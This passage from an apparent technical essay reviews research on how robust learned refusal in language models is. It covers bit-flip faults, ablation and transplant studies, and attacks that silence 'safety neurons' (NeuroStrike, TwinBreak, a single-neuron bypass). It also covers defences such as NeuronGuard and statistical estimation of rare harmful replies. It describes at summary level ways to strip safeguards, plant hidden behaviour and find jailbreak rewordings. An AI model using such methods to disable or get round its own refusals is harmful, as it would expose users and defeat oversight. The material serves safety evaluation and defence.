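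Their remedy is to spread the large activation over many positions. The method is a *rotation*, which mixes the activations in a way that the weights can exactly undo. For two activations a and b, the simplest version is:

a and b become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The software applies the same rotation to the two weights that multiply the activations. Suppose the activations are 6 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.5 and 1. The neuron's sum is 6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2. After the rotation, the activations are about 4.38 and 4.10, the weights are about 1.06 and −0.35, and the sum is still 3.2. But a fault that adds 1 to the first weight now changes the sum by about 4.38 instead of 6.

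Repeating the step with more positions spreads the value further, and each doubling of the number of positions divides it by √2. A value of 6 spread over 512 positions adds only about 0.27 to each. To save time, Liu and Chen mix the smaller activations less thoroughly than the largest ones. They don't claim that every activation shrinks, because contributions from several activations can add up in the same position.

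The software rotates the weights once, before anyone uses the model, but it has to rotate the activations every time the model runs. In the four models that Liu and Chen timed, this made processing input 5% to 14% slower and generating output up to 10% slower. Rounding the rotated weights back to 8 bits also changes the model's answers, although the effect was small.

The researchers also ran 1,000 trials with random flips on each of four models larger than OPT-125M, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 3.4% of the trials and the other three in 0.1% or 0.2%. With the rotation, none collapsed, though Liu and Chen warn that this doesn't mean the risk is zero. An older rotation designed for compressing models did equally well in this test, so the benefit against random flips seems to come from rotation in general rather than from the details of the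 new method.

Flips that the researchers selected to do as much damage as possible were harder to resist. Each of the eight unprotected models collapsed after between 2 and 18 of them. With the rotation, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips, another small model withstood 98, and the other six withstood all 100 in the test. Reproducing the damage from one of the original critical bits took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips, depending on the model. An attacker might find a way to break the rotated model with fewer flips, so these figures are not a guaranteed minimum.

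The fault model also leaves out some stored numbers, including the scale factors. One damaged scale factor alters a whole group of weights, and the rotation does nothing to prevent that.

### Losing ability is different from losing a safeguard

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Liu and Chen also gave the damaged models multiple-choice questions, another test of general ability. They didn't test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

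A chatbot with a perplexity in the thousands produces gibberish. It would probably stop refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it couldn't explain it either. The service would be broken, and users would notice immediately. A flip that removed the refusals and left everything else intact would be far more dangerous, and it might hardly change the perplexity. A campaign that defines failure as perplexity above 100 would count that flip as harmless.

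Damage from a few chosen flips isn't always so obvious. Other researchers whom Liu and Chen cite have used flips to plant hidden behaviour in a network or to change which tools an AI agent uses. The rotation also may not protect refusals, because it weakens faults that large activations amplify, and a safeguard might depend on weights that multiply ordinary activations.

To look for faults that remove a safeguard, an engineer would have to give each damaged model harmful requests and judge whether the replies were compliant and useful. That takes much longer than one second per fault. It makes sense to find out first whether refusal depends on a small part of the network, which is easier to test by silencing larger parts than by flipping bits.

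## Whether a learned safeguard has a single point of failure

Refusal training adjusts billions of weights slightly, and nothing in the training algorithm confines refusal to one place in the network. One would therefore expect refusal to depend on a great many weights at once. If it does, losing any one part should barely weaken it.

Tests with random damage seem to support this. A small language model usually kept its general ability even after Liu and Chen flipped about 200,000 of its bits. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) silenced randomly chosen parts of six chat models, which hardly weakened the internal signal that leads to a refusal. But these tests measure only the average effect of random damage, which can hide a single point of failure.

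To test a chosen part of a model, researchers can move it into a model that doesn't refuse and see whether that model starts refusing. They can also silence a part of a model that does refuse, which is called *ablation*, and see whether the refusals stop.

### Moving refusal into another model

Each layer of a typical language model has two main components. The *attention* component combines information from different positions in the text, and the *feed-forward* component, or MLP, then processes each position separately. The neurons in the studies below are in the feed-forward components.

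Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which model component is responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Both models in a pair have the same layout, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, but only one has had safety training. One of the safety-trained models, RealSafe-R1-7B, is a DeepSeek model trained further on about 15,000 examples, a third of which were *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

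The researchers made hybrids by copying some of the safety-trained model's weights into its partner, then tested each hybrid on harmful requests from three benchmarks. They chose 30 requests from each benchmark that the safety-trained model had refused and its partner had answered, and they read every reply themselves. The table shows how many requests each hybrid refused.

| Pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
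|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe | Feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | Feed-forward | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In every comparison, the feed-forward weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights, with the smallest ratio being 27 to 10. In a larger test of only the RealSafe pair, with 100 harmful requests, the feed-forward weights recovered 61 refusals and the attention weights recovered 8.

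The attention weights still matter. The researchers chose 30 SGXSTest requests that the complete safety-trained Llama model refused. Its attention weights alone produced none of those refusals and its feed-forward weights alone produced only 4, so most of the refusals apparently needed both.

The feed-forward weights also brought unwanted refusals. In the larger test, the RealSafe hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, although the researchers had picked requests likely to trigger such refusals.

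### Parts that don't add up

Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers, which gave seven blocks for the RealSafe pair and eight for the Llama pair. They copied one block at a time and counted the refusals. If the blocks worked independently on different requests, these counts would add up to the number of refusals from copying all the blocks together. They often don't:

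| Pair and benchmark | Single blocks, added up | All blocks together |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 25 | 19 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 17 | 17 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 47 | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 3 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 17 |

On AdvBench, the RealSafe blocks tested one at a time produced more refusals in total than there were requests, so several blocks must have been able to make the model refuse the same request. The Llama blocks produced almost no refusals alone but many more together. An engineer who tested the Llama blocks one at a time on AdvBench would have seen one refusal in eight tests and might have concluded that the feed-forward weights hardly matter.

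The researchers also built combinations of blocks, starting with the best one and adding whichever remaining block helped most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. Ties on SGXSTest weaken this evidence. No Llama block produced any refusals on its own, so the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers, and five RealSafe blocks tied at 3 refusals each.

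In five of the six searches, adding a block lowered the number of refusals at least once. Adding the last block to the RealSafe hybrid reduced its refusals on TwinPrompt from 24 to 19, and adding a seventh block to the Llama hybrid reduced its refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4.

If these drops are real, they undermine the use of cut sets. Fault tree analysis usually assumes that once a set of faults causes the accident, further faults can't prevent it. But if adding a safety-trained block can lower refusal, removing one can raise it, so a second fault could undo the harm from the first. An engineer then couldn't identify every dangerous combination from a list of minimal cut sets and would have to test the combinations directly.

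Some of the drops may be chance, because the models' outputs are partly random. The RealSafe hybrid with all seven blocks copied is the same model whatever order they were copied in, yet it refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless requests from a fourth benchmark, OR-Bench, in three tests, one for each order. In the larger test, the last block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61 out of 100. The search also always picks the highest score, which makes it more likely to pick a lucky one. The gap between 3 and 21 refusals in the Llama pair is much harder to explain by chance and is enough to show that the effects of single blocks don't predict their joint effect.

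### Removing the parts that refusal seems to use

Moving weights into a model shows what can make it refuse, but researchers have to remove parts of a working safeguard to find out what it depends on.

Attention components consist of units called heads, which work in parallel. Chu and colleagues looked for heads that respond to harmful words in the request, neurons that strengthen the resulting signal, and heads that help turn the signal into a refusal. They ranked these parts by how strongly each seemed involved and silenced the highest-ranked 1%, 3% or 5%. They then gave each model harmful requests with a jailbreak attached, a string of text that an automatic search had produced. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier judged safe.

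| Model | Intact | 1% silenced | 3% silenced | 5% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 75 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaMA2 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral | 51 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Guanaco | 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 55 | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Silencing 1% of the parts nearly ended safe replies from LLaMA3, whereas LLaMA2 lost its resistance gradually. An engineer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to the next, even from the same developer. (The rise from 3 to 9 for Guanaco is probably chance, since that model hardly resisted the jailbreak to begin with.)

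The classifier labeled 98% of LLaMA3's replies harmful, and it would probably have labeled gibberish safe. So the model could still write harmful replies after losing its safeguard, whereas other bit flips ruin a model's general ability.

However, the test combined the ablation with a jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, every intact model except Guanaco refused nearly all harmful requests, and the table doesn't show how ablating 1% of neurons would affect those refusals. A language model can also have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so 1% is likely to be thousands of neurons. The ablations show that refusal can depend on a small share of a network, but not that it has a single point of failure.

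In the Apple study *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) reported that interfering with one neuron was enough to bypass refusal in seven models.

### Parts that take over when another is missing

When an engineer ablates (silences) one part of a network, later parts may change their activity and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair* or the *hydra effect*.

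Self-repair can happen without any part detecting the damage. Many networks rescale the signal from earlier layers to a standard size before the next component uses it. Suppose two parts contribute 4 and 3 to the signal, at right angles to each other. The signal's length is then 5, because 4² + 3² = 5². After rescaling to a length of 1, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.6. If the engineer silences the part that contributed 4, only the 3 remains, and rescaling turns it into 1 instead of 0.6, even though the output of the part that produced it hasn't changed.

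A later part can also respond to what is missing. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 3. Part A normally adds 5 to the score. Part B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 4 when A is silent:

| Silenced | A adds | B adds | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | Refuses |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

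An engineer who tests one part at a time finds nothing wrong here and might conclude that neither part matters, even though refusal depends entirely on the two of them. In fault tree analysis, A and B form a two-member minimal cut set. The engineer wouldn't find B by looking for the most active parts either, because B is inactive until someone silences A. If later training damaged B, nobody would notice as long as A worked, much like the latent failures that the aviation rules treat separately.

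Chu and colleagues report a result that might involve self-repair. They swapped the output of the heads that respond to harmful words between a harmful request and a harmless one, leaving everything else unchanged. In five models, putting the harmless output into the harmful run removed between 19.5% and 34.6% of the difference in the refusal signal. In LLaMA3 it removed only 0.7%. Yet LLaMA3 was the model that collapsed when the researchers silenced the top 1% across the three groups. An engineer who had run only the swap would have thought these heads almost irrelevant to LLaMA3. The researchers suggest that LLaMA3's signal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. It may also depend mainly on the other two groups, so the result doesn't prove that other components took over.

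The effect of strengthening parts can be just as hard to predict. Under the strongest jailbreak in the study, LLaMA3 gave safe replies to 14% of requests. Doubling the output of both groups of heads raised this to 89%, but strengthening the neurons as well reduced it to 27%.

### Three different claims

The evidence so far bears on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- One part is enough to break the safeguard.
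- One part contains the safeguard.
- No single part can break the safeguard.

One component's failure can disable a safeguard even if that component doesn't contain the whole safeguard. A blown main fuse puts out every light in a house, though the fuse produces no light itself. Similarly, silencing one neuron might stop a model from refusing even if thousands of other neurons recognise the harmful request and word the reply. A part can also contain everything needed for refusal without being a single point of failure, if another part does the same job.

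Zong and colleagues used transplants to test whether any of their blocks contained the safeguard. None did, since the best one recovered only 10 of 30 refusals, but this doesn't show that the safeguard is hard to break. The result from Kazemi and colleagues is about breaking the safeguard, and doesn't show that refusal is stored in one neuron.

Verification needs the claim that no single part can break the safeguard. It has the same form as the result of a clean campaign on a bootloader. If C is the failure condition, the claim is:

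for every part p: C is false when p has a fault

The claim that one part is enough to break the safeguard is the exact opposite:

for some part p: C is true when p has a fault

Verification has to show that no single part's failure disables the safeguard, so one counterexample refutes the claim, however many other parts turn out to be harmless. For the seven models in the Apple study, the search has already found a counterexample. This doesn't prove that every other model has a neuron whose failure alone disables refusal, but a developer can no longer assume that training has spread refusal widely enough to rule it out.

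C still needs an exact definition. Intact models sometimes comply with harmful requests, so a single harmful reply from a damaged model isn't good evidence that the fault caused it. An engineer could define C as true if the damaged model complies with more than 5 of 100 requests that the intact model reliably refuses. The engineer chooses that limit, and a part whose failure slightly weakens refusal could count as a single point of failure under a lower one.

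### Training a model to refuse with neurons silenced

If refusal depends on too few neurons, a developer can try to train the model so that it doesn't. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, do this while the model is learning some other task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The method starts by finding the neurons that matter most for safety:

1. Run the model on 750 harmful and 750 harmless requests and record the neurons' activations.
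2. For each layer, fit a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a request is harmful. It gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold.
3. Mark the 5% of neurons with the largest weights as safety neurons.

During training, the model then processes each harmful request twice, once normally and once with the safety neurons set to zero. The training algorithm tries to make this sum as small as possible:

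safety loss = normal refusal loss + silenced refusal loss + difference between the two runs

A refusal loss is low if the model gives a standard refusal a high probability. For a single fragment of text, it is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The last term, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities in the two runs. If the silenced model gives a fragment the probability p and the normal model gives it q, the term is:

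difference = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum runs over all possible next fragments and is zero if the two runs give the same probabilities.

The safety neurons are set to zero in the silenced run, so only the other neurons can learn to produce the refusal there. The method repeats the search every 200 training steps. If neurons that have learned to produce the refusal are now among the top 5%, the method silences them too, and others have to learn to produce it. The method thus deliberately creates the kind of backup that self-repair provides by accident.

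Training for safety can conflict with training for the other task. Suppose training for the task would change two weights by (1, 0) and training for safety would change them by (−1, 1). Adding these gives (0, 1), so the task makes no progress. When two changes conflict like this, the method picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other. If it picks the safety change, (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and the sum is (1, 1).

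Gao and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights against attacks including NeuroStrike, which silences the neurons that seem responsible for refusal.

| Model | Harmful replies, no defence | Harmful replies, NeuronGuard | Accuracy on film reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89% | 4% | 93%, 92% |
| Qwen | 83% | 2% | 92%, 89% |
| Falcon | 81% | 2% | 94%, 93% |

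Five kinds of jailbreak that do not modify the neurons succeeded 15% to 41% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with NeuronGuard.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. With refusal training alone, the Llama model still gave harmful replies 71% of the time under NeuroStrike. Adding the silenced runs without the difference term gave 78%, so silencing neurons during training didn't help unless the training also kept the two runs alike. Using a fixed list of safety neurons gave 29%, compared with 4% when the method updated the list. This suggests that refusal moves to other neurons during training, so a list of important neurons goes out of date.

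A theorem accompanies these results, but it says less about the released model than the experiments do. Its main part supposes that a layer has s safety neurons, that an attacker can exploit each one with probability α, and that exploiting one is enough:

probability of success = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If the defence puts a share ρ of these neurons out of reach, the exponent falls to (1 − ρ)s. With 100 neurons and a 1% chance of success on each, putting half of them out of reach lowers the attacker's overall probability of success from about 63% to 39%. This calculation assumes that the neurons are independent, although one weakness could affect many of them, and that the attacker interferes only with safety neurons. Most importantly, the protected neurons are out of reach in the proof because they stay at zero, but in the released model they are active again, so an attacker can interfere with them.

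### Surviving one ablation and failing another

A model that has learned to refuse with certain neurons silenced might not refuse when others are silenced. Gao and colleagues tested this with two attackers who know how the defence works. The first removes safety neurons in five rounds, searching again after each round for neurons that have taken over. It produced harmful replies 9% of the time, compared with 83% without the defence. The second uses a more flexible classifier to find neurons that a simple one might miss, and it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 75% without the defence. The protection therefore extends beyond the exact ablations used in training. However, both attackers choose neurons by whether their activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so they could miss an important component whose activations don't.

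Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, provide a broader test. They identified the safety neurons once, using an attack called TwinBreak, then gradually removed them, most important first, while training the model to prefer safe replies. At the end, they restored all the neurons. They then attacked the finished models with TwinBreak, with NeuroStrike, and by removing a single pattern of activity that runs across many neurons. Scores range from 0, for replies of no use to someone seeking harm, to 1. Each cell gives the score before and after the training.

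| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Activity pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74, 0.33 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.09 |

(The TwinBreak scores use the most harmful reply from five rounds of removal, which makes them higher than a single round would.)

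For Gemma and the larger Llama model, the protection carried over very well to attacks not used in training, but it carried over only partly for the smaller Llama model. Qwen resisted two of the attacks well, but NeuroStrike still scored 0.44 against it. Testing Qwen only with TwinBreak would not have revealed this weakness.

Circuit Breaker, an older defence in the same study, failed this test much more clearly. It trains a model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful replies. On Llama-3-8B it lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.81 to 0.16, but the NeuroStrike score only from 0.84 to 0.79. Both attacks remove neurons, yet Circuit Breaker's resistance to TwinBreak was almost no evidence that it would resist NeuroStrike.

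The choice of neurons matters in training too. Gemma's TwinBreak score was 0.23 when the researchers removed safety neurons during training, 0.50 when they removed random neurons instead, and 0.52 when they removed none. Tripling the attack rounds to 15 raised the scores of the four trained models to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below those of the untrained ones. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say that current methods for finding safety neurons are imperfect, and that they didn't directly measure how widely their training had spread refusal. They also leave out attackers who retrain the model, which tampering tests address.

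Defences of this kind protect against only some types of fault, just as the duplicated instructions in the bootloader protected against skips but not bit flips. NeuronGuard's training covers groups of neurons that go silent, but not neurons stuck at other values, damaged attention heads or faulty weights. A model that copes well with the loss of 5% of its neurons might cope badly with one of these other faults.

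Neither defence comes with a test that silences every neuron in turn. At a minute per neuron, 100 machines could finish such a test on a network with two million neurons in about two weeks. A clean result would establish that silencing any one neuron doesn't stop the network from refusing the tested requests. It wouldn't establish what happens when a neuron and its backup fail together. Two million neurons form about two trillion pairs, and testing them all at a minute each would take almost four million machine-years.

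## Failures with no fault present, and what testing can bound

Testing a model by silencing each neuron in turn would still miss the failures that occur when every weight has its trained value.

Fault injection starts with a system that behaves correctly and tests which changes make it fail. Researchers working with neural networks often build that assumption of correct behavior into their scoring. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped bits in three image-recognition networks and counted a fault as harmful only if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. For a test with traffic-camera pictures, they kept only those that the intact network had classified correctly. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of faults, but it excludes every picture that the network gets wrong without them.

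The protection they tested has the same limit. Harmful bit flips usually produce very large numbers, so they added checks that compare activations with the range seen in normal use. When they flipped one of the bits in a weight that were most likely to matter, the checks detected more than 99% of the flips that caused a wrong answer. They had also confirmed that the checks never went off without a fault. A fault detector should behave this way, but it means the checks would not go off if the intact network misclassified one of the test pictures.

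### Two standards for two kinds of hazard

Carmakers already treat these problems separately. ISO 26262, the standard with percentage targets for hardware faults, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation fall under ISO 21448, the standard for *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to brake for pedestrians. ISO 26262 covers the hazard if the network misses someone because of a flipped bit, while ISO 21448 covers it if the network misses someone because its training pictures included hardly any people with large umbrellas. Error-correcting memory helps with the flipped bit but not with the gap in training, because in that case the weights were inadequate before they were stored.

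The second kind of hazard is also harder to search for, because engineers can list a car's components but not every scene its camera might record. When they have little experience to go on, engineers use prototypes and simulations to look for dangerous situations. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these experiments are often massive and still incomplete.

Learned refusal mostly has this second problem, because training covers a finite set of requests and a user can always word a new one in a way that resembles none of them.

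### Asking an intact model again

Even when a request is familiar, a chatbot can refuse it many times and then comply, because it usually picks each fragment of text at random, with higher-scoring fragments more likely to be picked.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this with 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models, without using jailbreaks or damaging the models. They first generated replies by always selecting each model's highest-scoring next token, which gives one fixed reply per request. They then sampled tokens at random and collected 10,000 replies per request from each model. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

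| Model | One fixed reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many requests, then, the intact model has a small probability of failing, which makes the effect of a fault much harder to measure. Suppose a fault doubles that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An engineer would need roughly 235,000 replies each from the damaged and intact models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A full campaign would have to repeat this test for every fault.

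### When the judge makes mistakes

With millions of replies, the judge that decides which ones are harmful is normally another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

Suppose an engineer injects a million faults into a chatbot, one at a time, and collects one reply for each. Exactly 100 of the replies are harmful. The judge is wrong 1% of the time, in both directions, so it flags:

harmful replies: 100 × 0.99 = 99

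harmless replies: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about 1% of the flagged faults are actually harmful. If none of the faults had been harmful, the judge would still have flagged about 10,000 of them, so this campaign could not have produced an empty list.

The engineer could send the flagged replies to a second judge. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about 100 false alarms and 98 of the harmful replies would remain. A third independent judge would leave one false alarm and 97 harmful replies, so the three judges together would miss three harmful replies.

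Judges may also share causes of error, like relief valves from the same batch. Two language models trained on similar text might both misclassify a chemistry lesson as a weapon recipe. If a tenth of their errors have a shared cause, the beta-factor formula gives a probability of 0.00108 that both are wrong, the same as for the valves. About 1,080 false alarms would remain after the second judge, and a third judge would hardly reduce that number.

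People could check the roughly 10,000 flagged replies in about 170 hours, at a minute each, but they would never see a harmful reply that the judge had passed as safe. If the chatbot had only one exploitable fault, there would be a 1% chance that the engineer declared the campaign clean after testing it.

Judge errors could also inflate the figures that Angell and colleagues reported. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was lower. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's replies. The same error rate would explain at most 18 percentage points of the 74-point increase for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of that increase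 is probably real, unless Llama's replies are harder to judge. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation of their method, and add that a sufficiently capable model could do harm that a judge doesn't detect.

An accurate judge still needs a cut-off between harmless and harmful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to score the toxicity of stories that a small model wrote. For the same model and stories, the probability of a toxic story was about 4 in 100,000 with the cut-off at 5 and about 29 in 100,000 with the cut-off at 3.

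### The rule of three

Now suppose that the judge makes no mistakes and that a chatbot gives no harmful replies in n test requests. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has the same probability p of causing a failure, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean test is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The engineer can rule out any value of p that would make a clean test very unlikely. With 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%, so the largest remaining value of p is the solution of:

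(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a day would give 1,000 harmful replies a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials. A single failure during the test would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

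Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty differently. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would therefore have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

Aircraft manufacturers need far less testing because they also have evidence from analyzing the design. If that analysis makes them 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. That confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks, so a chatbot's developer can't use it to reduce testing.

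The rule of three gives an upper bound on risk only for requests drawn from the same distribution as the test. The engineer has to choose test requests at random from the kind of traffic the chatbot will receive, and that traffic must not change afterwards. The trials also have to be independent. Sending one request 3,000 times measures how often that request fails but gives almost no information about the others.

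### Attackers don't choose at random

Suppose one in a million ways of wording a request gets past a chatbot's safeguard. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 99.7% chance of missing all of them, and the engineer would correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can post it online, and it will work every time for the attacker and for anyone who copies it.

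The attacker may not have to search for long. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways. The rewordings were not meant to trick the models under test, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording.

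An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. By the rule of three, a request that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000.

### Forecasting the worst request

Testing a chatbot on as many requests as it will receive in use is usually impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful reply to each request, instead of recording only whether one reply was harmful. With this method, a test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing.

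They found that the worst request in a set tends to get worse in a regular way as the set grows. If its probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is:

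worst of 10,000 requests: about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%

worst of 100,000 requests: about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. They tried this on four versions of Claude, a language model, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence per substance, which is quick but ignores every other way of giving away the same information.

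Forecasts based on between 100 and 1,000 requests predicted the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Some misses were large, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. In a smaller test that used complete replies and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a certain keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, so a developer can't treat them as upper bounds. They also assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

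### Checking estimates against known answers

Estimates of the probability of a very rare failure are hard to check because the true probability is usually unknown. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, got around this by using tiny models with one, two or four layers. They defined the rare event as the model choosing one particular fragment of text next, and ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types. This gave them reliable probabilities for events as rare as one in a billion. They then tested several methods for estimating these probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

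Some of the methods search for inputs that cause the event and then correct for having searched. Others extrapolate from the model's ordinary activations without searching for such inputs. One of these splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts vary independently.

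The search methods gave the better estimates. But Wu and Hilton point out that a search can fail even when the probability is easy to calculate. Nobody knows how to find an input with a chosen SHA-256 checksum, though a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it. A chatbot that misbehaved only after a secret password would pose a similar problem.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and judged the search methods less favourably. For the rarest events, these methods often found no suitable input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. This adjustment would not be possible in a real safety test, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

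Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without that adjustment and added their own method, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on two of the models and tied with the recombination method on the third.

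The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and it did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Overestimating is the safer mistake in a safety test, but the method can still underestimate a particular failure, so its estimate isn't an upper bound either.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

For real chatbots, researchers can fix the request and estimate how often a harmful reply would appear. Angell and colleagues did this with *importance sampling*. They altered the model's activations so that it complied more often, collected replies from the altered model, and gave each harmful reply a weight to correct for the change:

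weight = probability of the reply in the intact model / its probability in the altered model

Suppose that half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and that the altered model is 5,000 times more likely than the intact one to give each of them. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimated rate of harmful replies for the intact model is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The engineer can get this estimate from a few hundred of the altered model's replies, whereas the intact model might give no harmful replies in its first 10,000.

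Angell and colleagues found that their estimates generally agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling produced no harmful reply. Some of their estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, and they had no direct-sampling figures to compare those with.

The correction works well only if the altered model produces the same sorts of harmful reply as the intact one. Suppose the intact model sometimes hides dangerous advice in a story, but the altered model nearly always gives it as a list. Most samples would contain no stories, so the estimate would usually be too low. If a story did appear, its weight in the estimate could be very large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters the model's weights instead of its activations, calls this problem *under-coverage* and warns that it can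 make an estimate unstable or cause it to collapse.

Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the altered model altogether. They start many replies with the intact model, pause at intervals, and copy the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards harm. Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each representing 1% of the total probability, and two of them look suspicious. The method might continue 50 copies of the suspicious ones and 50 of the rest:

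weight of each suspicious copy: 2% / 50 = 0.04%

weight of each other copy: 98% / 50 = 1.96%

If five of the suspicious copies end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Liu, Didier and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped. A poor grouping only makes it less precise.

The comparison of methods used Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per estimate. The table shows the difference between the average of five estimates and the result of 10,000 direct samples.

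| Harm category | Direct sampling | Error, importance sampling | Error, copying method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
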